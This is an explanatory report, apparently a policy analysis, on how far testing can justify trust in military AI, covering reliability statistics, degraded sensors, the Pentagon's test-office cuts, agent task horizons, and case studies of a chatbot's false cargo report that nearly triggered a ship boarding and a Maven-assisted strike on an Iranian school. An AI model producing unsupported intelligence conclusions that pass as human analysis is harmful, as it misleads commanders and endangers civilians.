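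The usual remedy is to collect new images, label them and retrain. For Ukraine, Maven's team gathered satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and detection scores began to recover. But a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and military volunteers had proved so inconsistent at labelling that the team turned to contractors. Images of enemy weapons are also scarce, so researchers increasingly generate artificial ones, which may lack the details of real ones. Manson points out that retraining takes time, and a force most wants the speed of AI in the opening days of a war.

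### Degraded sensors

A model can only use what the sensor delivers. Some naval drones have one camera, and a drop of spray on its lens can make the model lose track of a ship. The model still receives an image of the usual size, but the ship's outline is blurred out, and the model may report nothing. If the test used clean footage, the score won't reflect this problem.

In the Mojave, soldiers had to wipe dust from a drone's lens before a flight. In a factory, grease on a camera or a drifting temperature probe could also degrade the data a model receives. A second camera helps, unless the same dirt or water covers both. Testers can also add blur, glare and missing readings to recorded data and measure how far accuracy falls before they trust the model in the field.

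### Opponents who adapt

An enemy, unlike the weather, adapts to a detector. Once soldiers learn that drones can recognise tanks from above, they cover their tanks with nets or branches. The detector's old test score was measured on tanks that looked different. If developers retrain the detector on camouflaged tanks, the enemy can change the camouflage.

In the Air Force Times article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives, where targets are in the open. His figure is an estimate, not a controlled measurement, but he sells such systems and would presumably prefer a higher number.

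A scripted test misses this kind of adaptation. At Fort Irwin the opposing force could act freely, which a British brigade commander said made the exercise more demanding. But an American unit playing the enemy can imitate only the jamming and camouflage its officers know about. Senior officers at the exercise said that drone technology and tactics were changing almost daily, so even a realistic test soon goes out of date.

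### Integration with older systems

In a laboratory, testers can give a model clean files in the right format. In the field, it depends on old cameras, radios, databases and displays, which different companies built for other purposes. Each component could pass its own test and the combined system could still fail. If a feed arrives late, the model may correctly mark where a vehicle was 30 seconds ago. If two systems use different map references, a correct detection can appear in the wrong place.

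Maven's developers obtained several years of drone video but couldn't use it because it was stored in cupboards and didn't work with current systems. At Fort Irwin, Anduril said its Bolt-M was connected to the command network. The soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed either said the drones they tested weren't connected or didn't know whether they were. Anduril may have been right, but soldiers who didn't know about the connection could make little use of it.

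### Users who differ from the testers

The people who run a demonstration often know the product better than anyone who will use it, including which menu to open and which lighting to avoid. A soldier may have had a few hours of training, and also has to carry the batteries, watch for the enemy and stay awake.

The Army kept vendors out of the training area at Fort Irwin so that soldiers would fight without contractor support. This made the trial more realistic but faults harder to diagnose. One soldier reported that Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone took up to ten minutes to set up and had a 30-second lag. The company called the lag "suspect", questioned what the set-up problem was, and said operators had received very little training. Both may have accurately described what they saw. If typical users can't get the stated performance with the training they receive, the buyer should plan around what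 those users achieve, or pay for more training and measure again.

One way to narrow this part of the gap is to have a system's future users test it during development. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Because these soldiers would also use the software, their testing could reveal problems with their workflow before the system spread. By September 2026, more than 100,000 people used Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of them had no part in those exercises, so the corps's results may not carry over to them.

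### How a weak detector can still help

The corps's results seem to conflict with the 60% figure, since a small staff using software that often misidentified objects matched a famous targeting cell. Much of the gain may have come from handling data. Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software cuts the gathering time by nine tenths and leaves the analysis time unchanged, 100 hours of work shrink to 12.7, which is nearly eight times faster without any improvement in recognising tanks.

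Detectors can also search images that nobody would otherwise look at. If analysts have time for a tenth of the footage and find 84% of the objects in it, they find 8.4% of all the objects. A detector that searches all the footage and finds 60% would find about seven times as many, assuming that the 84% and the 60% both measure the share of objects found. But analysts then have to spend time rejecting false detections. At ten false detections per square kilometre, an area of 100 square kilometres produces 1,000, which would take an analyst almost three hours to reject at ten seconds each.

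Practical results support the claim of speed. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) reports that Maven helped the corps pass Ukraine 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. The head of the US agency for satellite intelligence said that one targeting cell had cut its work from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). In at least one case, Maven also detected a person faster than an analyst, who had taken 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view before a drone strike. Maven found him in less than a second when the team later ran the same video through it.

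Such gains do not necessarily reduce harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The military may hold better data in secret. A faster targeting cell can use the time it saves to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets, which could have opposite effects on civilians.

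### What a failed trial is evidence of

Anduril and the Army both argue that trials exist to expose failures. Army leaders told C4ISRNET (2020) that they had designed the first Project Convergence to be hard. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Army, ahead of the 2026 exercise, said it wanted to see how NGC2 coped with desert heat before awarding more contracts. The argument is a good one, because a programme that reports no failures may have tested only easy cases, and a drone that overheats in California does far less harm than one that overheats in a war.

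The argument is strongest when the trial comes before anyone relies on the system. The Air Force's detector meets that condition because it was experimental, but Anduril's Altius drone does not. Anduril sent about 100 of the drones to Ukraine in 2023, and Ukrainian soldiers stopped using them in 2024 after crashes and missed targets. The crashes in Florida came a year later. The drones used in Ukraine and Florida may have been different versions, but the soldiers in Ukraine were in effect testing the product while depending on it.

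Faults found in a trial also have to be fixed, and the trial repeated under the same conditions. The Army's evaluators sensibly match soldiers' complaints with digital logs to find causes, and they say vendors are correcting software faults between events. But by August 2026 they had no results on NGC2 to share from the exercise. Until they publish how often the repaired systems work, outsiders can't tell how many faults remain.

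Even a successful repeat supports trust only in similar conditions. Maven's image-detection algorithms learned to work in the desert and then failed in jungle and snow. In 2020 the commander of the first exercise, in the Arizona desert, said that troops who could accomplish the mission there could do it "almost anywhere on Earth". That may be fair for engines and radios, which heat and dust strain severely, but it is a bad rule for image detectors.

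## How much testing supports how much trust

When a repaired system completes its repeat trial without an error, a commander can calculate how much reliability the result supports. That level depends on the number of trials and is usually lower than people expect.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a detector labels each vehicle correctly with probability R, and one result has no effect on the next. It then labels n vehicles in a row correctly with probability R^n. A detector that is right 95% of the time gets ten in a row right in 60% of attempts, so ten successes are weak evidence that a detector is any better than that. It gets 59 in a row right in just under 5% of attempts, so after 59 straight successes, either the detector is right at least 95% of the time or it was unusually lucky. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that its reliability is at least 95%.

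In general, n trials without a failure support a reliability of R at 95% confidence if R^n is at most 0.05. The smallest such n is ln(0.05)/ln(R), rounded up. The last column of the table gives the number of trials needed if exactly one of them fails.

| Reliability supported | Trials, no failures | Trials, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
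| One failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours | about 4.7 billion hours |

At high reliabilities, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the failure probability, so demonstrating 99.9% reliability takes ten times as many trials as demonstrating 99%. A single machine would take about 342,000 years to run for 3 billion hours.

In the earlier threshold example, acting on a maintenance alert without checking it required 87.5% reliability. It would take 23 correct alerts in a row to support that figure. Acting on a strike nomination without checking it required 99.875% reliability, which would take 2,396 correct nominations in a row to support. A weapons programme that can afford only 20 test firings, and succeeds in all of them, can claim at most 86% reliability.

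The level of confidence is also a choice. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, mentions that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, 69 successes without a failure are enough to claim 99% reliability, so a buyer should find out which level a vendor used.

One failure in 59 trials lowers the supported reliability from 95% to about 92%. Testers should fix the number of trials and the permitted failures before they start. If they instead add 34 trials after seeing one failure, and all 34 succeed, they might use the figure for 93 trials with one failure. Under that procedure, a detector that is right only 95% of the time would pass in 7.5% of attempts instead of 5%, because it has two chances to pass. If the developer repairs the fault by retraining the model, it is safest to restart the count from zero, since the earlier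 successes belong to a different version.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the system stays the same and that the test inputs are a random sample of those it will receive in use. All three assumptions can fail when an AI system is deployed.

Images from one drone flight are not independent, so 2,995 frames from ten flights may provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. A better test uses a few frames from each of many flights on different days.

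After a new model version or a change of sensitivity setting, the old trials describe a system that is no longer in use.

Even a large random sample of last summer's inputs won't represent this winter's. An opponent causes a worse problem, because he doesn't choose inputs at random. A paint pattern that fools a detector might turn up once in a million ordinary images, so 2,995 trials would almost certainly miss it. An opponent who discovers the pattern could paint it on every launcher.

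Testers also need to know the right answers. If analysts write the answer key and mislabel 2% of the vehicles, even a perfect detector will appear to be wrong 2% of the time, and no number of trials could support a claim that it is 99.9% accurate.

### How an average hides a bad condition

Suppose a detector passes all 299 independent trials, which supports 99% reliability. The testers mostly worked in good weather, so only 4 of the trials were in snow. Another 240 were by day and 55 at night. Applying the formula to each condition separately gives very different results.

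| Condition | Trials, all successful | Reliability supported |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 240 | 98.8% |
| Night | 55 | 94.7% |
| Snow | 4 | 47% |
| All three, in this mix | 299 | 99% |

A detector that is wrong half the time in snow would have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four snow trials. A unit fighting in winter therefore can't rely on the 99% figure, even though the testers reported it honestly and saw no failures.

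Supporting a claim of 99% reliability in each of three conditions takes 299 trials per condition, or 897 in total. Three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain make 45 combinations, which would need 13,455 trials. Few programmes can run that many. The rest can test most heavily where an error would do most harm, and forbid use in conditions they haven't tested.

In a September 2025 safety update, the driverless taxi company Waymo (2025) sensibly did not compare its cars with human drivers in Atlanta and Mountain View, where the cars had driven too few miles. It also left both cities out of its overall average.

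### The limits that engineers found in 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or on average once in 10 billion hours. Ten copies running day and night would take about 114,000 years to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

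They also estimated how much testing developers would need to reach the target by fixing bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But developers tend to find the common bugs first, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

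Testing is more practical for systems that make decisions rarely. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, if a system makes one decision a day and testers can run each case in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. They pointed out that flight controls are far from this case because they handle ten or more inputs a second. Some infrastructure software does make decisions this rarely, such as a model that forecasts the next day's electricity demand. However, a power grid produces only 365 days of real data a year, so testers would have to invent most of the cases.

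The same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, where they considered good development practice and the record of earlier products as well as testing. They found that even combining all three would not support the most extreme claims of dependability. Developers might build a system that dependable, but they could not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

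Littlewood and Strigini proposed designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which a plant's safety analysis could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate protection, like the conventional shutdown device on the boiler in the earlier example.

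In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini still held this view, but they objected to readers who had taken 1 in 10,000 as a universal limit. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its owner can collect. A protection system with a few lines of code is much easier to assess than a national air traffic system. Littlewood and Strigini were also disappointed that, after 20 years, engineers had collected little evidence on how well recommended development practices worked.

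### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the same hundred cars would need to drive about 5 billion miles, or about 225 years, to show that they were safer. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

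Waymo grew out of Google's project. Its figures for each city add up to about 271 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. Its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), and at that rate 5 billion miles would take about 24 years instead of 225.

These miles have produced strong evidence about serious crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. This implies that its cars had about three such crashes and human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal safety authorities receive the fleet's crash data.

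The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to support a claim that its cars match the human death rate. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo's headline figure avoids this problem by counting deaths together with serious injuries, which are more common. Its record in a single city can also be weak evidence. Average drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta. Waymo's cars had none, but average drivers would also have none about 30% of the time.

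Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, so their record is no evidence about an uncrewed army truck on a muddy track. The software also changed over those years, so the total combines results from a series of versions. Waymo gathered most of this evidence on public roads, so the public bore some of the risk while the company was still learning how safe its cars were.

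### Tests that look for failures

Counting alone is so slow that other evidence is needed too. RAND's suggestions for cars included accelerated testing, simulators, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

Random testing is an inefficient way to find rare faults. If a fault affects one input in 100,000, random testing takes an average of 100,000 trials to find it, but an engineer who suspects the fault can write a test for it in a morning. Testing a flight plan that contained two waypoints with the same code might have revealed the fault that stopped Britain's flight planning software in 2023.

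The zero-failure formula doesn't apply to results from tests designed to make a system fail. A detector that fails on 30 of 100 images chosen to fool it isn't 70% reliable, because most images in actual use will be easier. If it passes all 100, a buyer has good reason to trust it more but can't convert that result into a reliability percentage.

If testers choose the images by condition instead, they can weight the results by how often each condition occurs, as in the earlier desert and jungle example. They can then run hundreds of trials in snow without exaggerating snow's effect on the overall failure rate.

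### Simulation

A simulator can run more trials in a night than an army could stage in a decade. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that simulation had eased the shortage of trials, but that the remaining doubt then concerns the simulator and the oracle, the method for deciding whether each answer is right. If a simulator draws snow on the ground but never on the camera lens, a detector could pass a million simulated snow scenes and still fail in a real blizzard.

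Testers can check a simulator by recreating real trials in it and seeing whether the system succeeds and fails in the same cases. The trials should include some that the simulator's builders never saw. If 59 out of 59 trials match, the simulator could still be wrong in 5% of cases, so a million simulated successes would not justify a claim of 99.9% reliability in the field.

The Pentagon wants to use digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of weapons, more often. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that, for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending, the Pentagon's test policies largely left out both digital twins and repeated rounds of testing. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

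### Silent running and staged release

In silent running, an AI system receives live data but nobody acts on its output. The operators do their normal work, and testers later compare the system's answers with theirs and with what actually happened. A cell that examines 50 vehicles a day would produce 2,995 trials in 60 days, all from its own cameras in its own theatre. (Vehicles seen on the same day may still share weather and terrain, so the number of independent trials would be lower.)

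The comparison can miss errors that the operators and the system share, such as a launcher that both overlook. Testers should therefore have a separate team examine some of the cases where the two agreed. Silent running also can't show how operators would react to the system's advice, or how a power plant would respond to settings that nobody applied.

An owner can learn about those effects by releasing the system in stages, starting with a few sites and tasks where an error does little harm. The zero-failure bound helps the owner decide how large each stage should be. After 299 successes and no failures, the failure probability could still be 1%, so the owner should be prepared for ten failures in the next 1,000 uses. If ten failures would be intolerable, the next stage has to be smaller or include a human check.

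Suppose someone has no earlier evidence about a system and considers every failure probability equally likely. After n successes and no failures, Bayes' rule gives about a one-half chance that the next n uses will all succeed. On these assumptions, a utility whose AI controller has run without error for a month has roughly even odds of a second such month, which is a good reason to keep staff ready to take over.

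### Using earlier evidence cautiously

Owners usually have some earlier evidence, such as a similar product's record or a careful design review. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor express this evidence as a starting belief and update it with test results. But an optimistic assessor can get almost any answer by starting with a favourable belief. Conservative Bayesian methods reduce this danger by requiring only a limited statement of the assessor's beliefs, then using the least favourable starting belief that fits it.

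Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails at most once in 1,000. The least favourable assumption is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. The odds in the system's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each success multiplies them by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, so the assessor needs 830 successes rather than 2,995.

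An assessor who was only 50% sure at the start would need 3,270 successes, so weak earlier evidence saves no testing. Assessors would struggle to justify being 90% sure of a new kind of AI model, because few comparable systems have long records. Littlewood and Strigini also found that a good development record followed by a long test without failures raised confidence, but not dramatically.

### The safety case

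A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out the claims, the evidence for each and the assumptions that connect them, so that an independent reviewer can look for gaps. Britain's Ministry of Defence has asked software contractors for a similar document on reliability, even in their bids.

For the launcher detector, the main claim might be that at least 90% of its flags are right in daylight over desert. The evidence would be the trials in those conditions. The assumptions might include a clean lens, the tested software version and an enemy who hasn't changed camouflage. For each assumption, the writers should explain how the crew would notice if it became false and what they should do then.

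Littlewood and Strigini suggested accounting for a doubtful assumption cautiously, by supposing that the system always fails when the assumption is false. If testing supports a failure rate of 0.1% with a clean lens, but the lens is dirty 2% of the time, the overall failure rate could be as high as 2.1%. Further trials with a clean lens would barely lower this figure, but a lens wiper could lower it a lot.

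A safety case can also give false comfort. The people who write it usually want approval, so they may collect favourable evidence and neglect the rest. A reviewer who only checks that every section is complete will not notice this. The reviewer needs time and expertise to question the assumptions, and should not answer to the programme's managers.

### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is responsible for much of this independent review for US weapons. The armed services run most tests themselves, but the office approves the operational test plans of major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate, including whether conditions were realistic.

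On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives his reasons. An internal review had found that the office did redundant and non-essential work, beyond what the law requires, that slowed the deployment of weapons. Hegseth also expected the change to save more than $300 million a year. According to DefenseScoop, a Pentagon spokesman said it would place greater trust in the combatant commands, which run military operations.

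GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows how the office shrank and then partly recovered.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
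| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Press reports give other totals from before the cut. A defence official counted 82 civilians and 12 military members, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). That count may cover people in post rather than authorised positions.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The staff cuts don't explain all of the drop. Military Times (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office had decided that others no longer needed oversight. Staff told GAO that even with the shorter list, they had more programmes each, or programmes outside their expertise. They also lost access to some test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

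In November 2025, Hegseth defended faster purchasing by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He is partly right, since soldiers who wait years for a good weapon are also in danger. But people often blame testing for delays that it only reveals. GAO's 2025 report traces many of these delays to programmes that began with unrealistic expectations of how well the weapon would do in tests.

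GAO's 2026 report warns of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it gives no confirmed case. A commander can often work around a known weakness, for example by not using a detector in snow, but can't work around one that nobody has recorded.

This matters most for programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a purchasing route meant to get new capabilities to troops faster. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programmes, and its staff worried that the armed services could use the route to avoid required tests. GAO made no formal recommendation, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

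## How errors add up in intelligence and targeting

Testers usually measure one component at a time, such as an image detector. A strike or an intelligence report depends on several components and people, and an error by any of them can spoil the result. The whole process can therefore be much less reliable than any of its parts.

### The chain calculation

A strike decision might involve six steps. A drone records a vehicle, a detector labels it, an analyst identifies the site, a database supplies the site's history, software ranks the target against others, and a commander approves the strike. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all six are right only 74% of the time (0.95^6), so more than one result in four contains at least one error. For the whole process to be right 95% of the time, each step would need to be 99.1% accurate. To reach the 99.875% that the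 earlier example required for an unchecked strike nomination, each step could make only about one error in 4,800.

Real errors are rarely independent. If each of the six steps failed in a different 5% of cases, the process would succeed only 70% of the time. If they all failed in the same 5%, perhaps because they depended on one wrong record, it would succeed 95% of the time. So a shared cause makes an error-free result more likely, but it also makes errors harder to catch, because the people checking probably depend on the same record.

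Suppose each step produces 5 errors in 100 uses, of which 3 come from old or wrong data and 2 from misreading good data. A checker who looks at the same data catches 80% of the misreadings but can't tell that the data is old or wrong, and so catches only 32% of all errors. A checker with fresh data, such as this week's satellite image, might catch 80% of both kinds. The table assumes that staff correct every error they catch and introduce no new ones.

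| Check after each step | Errors left per 100 uses of a step | Chance that all six steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 74% |
| One, with the same data | 3.4 | 81% |
| Two, with the same data | 3.1 | 83% |
| One, with fresh data | 1 | 94% |
| Two, each with its own fresh data | 0.2 | 99% |

A third or tenth check using the same data would still leave the result at 83%, because it wouldn't correct the errors in the data. If the same AI model does the checking, it will also repeat some of its own misreadings, and a different model may make some of the same ones.

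A single check at the end would have to catch 80% of flawed results to match checking after every step. About 95% of the results would then be right, with a sixth of the work. But a reviewer at the end usually sees a finished report or a marked point on a map, and unless he can also see the evidence behind it, he will probably catch far fewer than 80%.

### Long tasks by AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work. Steps are difficult to count, so a simple model measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need for it, which may be much longer than the agent takes. The model assumes a constant chance of failure per minute of this time, as engineers do for a pump in the middle of its life. If an agent completes tasks of length h half the time, it completes tasks of length t with probability 2^(−t/h).

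For an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time, the model predicts:

| Required chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds |

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures these task lengths, mostly with software tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks of at least 16 hours half the time. For 80% success, its estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the 5 hours 9 minutes that the constant-failure model predicts. One likely reason is that tasks differ in more than length. An agent may fail some short tasks every time because it lacks a skill they require, and finish some very long ones that are mostly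 routine.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the 50% figure is at the edge of what it can test. If the true figure were 24 hours, the constant-failure model would predict 7 hours 44 minutes at 80% and fit even worse. The 80% figure is a better starting point because it is well within the range METR can measure. A constant failure rate that matches it gives 8 minutes at 99% success instead of 14. METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of task length, and such a curve through both figures gives about 4 minutes. These are all extrapolations, and intelligence work may differ a lot from software. Still, an operator told that an agent can do two days' work shouldn't expect to leave it unsupervised for that long.

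Checks during a task can make a correct result much more likely. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task correctly. If a person reviews the work after each hour's worth, catches 80% of errors and has the agent correct them, the chance rises to 87% under the constant-failure model. If the agent's own model reviews the work instead and catches only 20% of errors, the chance rises to 58%.

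### The Chinese cargo ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The fullest retelling, Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, gives enough detail to follow the error step by step.

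That spring, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. The report circulated through the military, and officials treated it like any other.

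Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and, according to two of the sources, armed personnel were getting ready to board. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source told CNN the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Officials called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

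The retellings differ slightly on who caught the error. Townhall credits a Special Operations Command analyst who reviewed the underlying work. But the posts by CNN reporter Zachary Cohen that Townhall quotes mention only "officials", as do the other retellings, so it is unclear whether an analyst found it.

After the chatbot misidentified the cargo, the result would have been wrong even if every later step had gone perfectly, because flying to the right ship and preparing the boarding team did not test the claim about the cargo. The second use of AI didn't test it either, and probably made matters worse, because officers expect a report in the standard format to come from a person's analysis of the evidence. If the report had said that a chatbot identified the cargo and had quoted the relevant lines of the manifest, a reader might have found the mistake before any aircraft took off.

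The claim was also about something rare, so the base rate matters, as it did for the launcher detector. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, and a chatbot detects every such ship but also wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. About ten in eleven of its reports will then be false. These numbers are invented, and the secret intelligence may have given the analyst better grounds for suspicion than they do, but a commander who receives such a report should ask what those grounds are.

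CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a better model would have avoided the mistake. One failure isn't enough to estimate an error rate. But according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

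The final check worked, but no retelling explains what prompted it. Officials may have looked again because boarding a Chinese ship could start a war. If so, a false report about a truck or a warehouse would probably not have received the same attention.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed small errors that added up rather than one catastrophic decision.

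The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The main US targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which retells a Bloomberg investigation, and Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describe several chances to correct the entry.

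| When | What could have revealed the school | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 and 2018 | Commercial satellite images showed separate walls and entrances, then a football pitch and painted play areas | The database entry stayed the same |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes and recorded them | The notes went into a system with no connection to the targeting database |
| Later years | Staff reviewed the building again | The database entry stayed the same |
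| Before the strike | Staff processed the site through Maven | Maven recommended it as a target for the first day |
| Before the strike | A specialist in civilian harm could have reviewed it | The rules didn't require a review, and none took place |

The Free Press Journal also mentions an earlier New York Times report that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls and football pitch that were visible in 2017 and 2018. Perhaps the images were older than reported or not detailed enough, but only the investigators' evidence could settle it.

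The usual kill chain involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and weapons crews. If each of these six groups independently noticed half of all wrong targets, only one wrong target in 64 would get past them all. But if they all rely on the same database entry, an error in that entry can get past every group. Investigators found that the people involved had remained highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility. Their agreement was weak evidence that it was one, because they had probably all started from the same wrong classification.

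A civilian harm specialist might have looked for different evidence, such as signs of daily civilian life around the site. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the staff who do this work by roughly 90% across the Pentagon, and that the team at US Central Command, which ran the strikes, had gone from ten people to one. A larger team might not have reviewed Minab, and a review might not have saved the school. But the football pitch had been visible in satellite images for eight years, so a reviewer who opened a recent one would have had a good chance of seeing it.

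As of late November, the Pentagon appears not to have released its findings on the strike, so the public account still depends mostly on anonymous officials. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest, although people familiar with the investigation said it had been all but complete for months. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. UN investigators have separately concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

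### What is known about AI's part

Maven recommended the site as a target while the site still had its old classification. According to officials familiar with the investigation, some staff at Central Command trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. It did not do so for Minab. Its users seem to have mistakenly assumed that it checked whether its many sources agreed.

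Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said users can come to expect more of a system than the contract promises. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't show that the earlier version was defective.

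Zee News says there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack a school. People made the final decision. None of these accounts explains how Maven ranked the site, whether a language model summarised the intelligence about it, whether the screen showed the age of the data, or how long anyone spent looking at it. Those details would help show whether AI made the error more likely or merely failed to stop it.

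The underlying error at Minab, old target data, could have killed people without any AI. In 1999 American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because US databases didn't contain its current address. At Minab, AI may have added to the danger by encouraging staff to believe that the software had checked the data, and by helping them process many more targets than they could examine carefully.

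Even a perfect new consistency check in Maven could not have used the analyst's 2019 notes to find the contradiction if Maven had no access to the system that held them. It might still have flagged the age of the entry or compared the entry with recent images. Connecting the two databases would have been a more direct remedy and wouldn't have required a better model.

### How much time 1,000 targets leave for checking

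American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If the single civilian harm specialist left at Central Command had reviewed 1,000 targets in a day without a break, he would have had 86 seconds for each. The former team of ten, splitting the targets and working around the clock, would have had 14 minutes for each.

Twenty reviewers working in parallel would have 29 minutes per target, and a hundred would have 2 hours 24 minutes. But people work in shifts, and 12-hour shifts halve these times. Reviewers also have different jobs. If twenty people have to cover six roles around the clock, the 29 minutes becomes less than five minutes per role. Adding analysts doesn't help a commander who must personally approve every target, because he still has only 86 seconds for each. He can delegate the approvals, but then he has to trust the people who make them.

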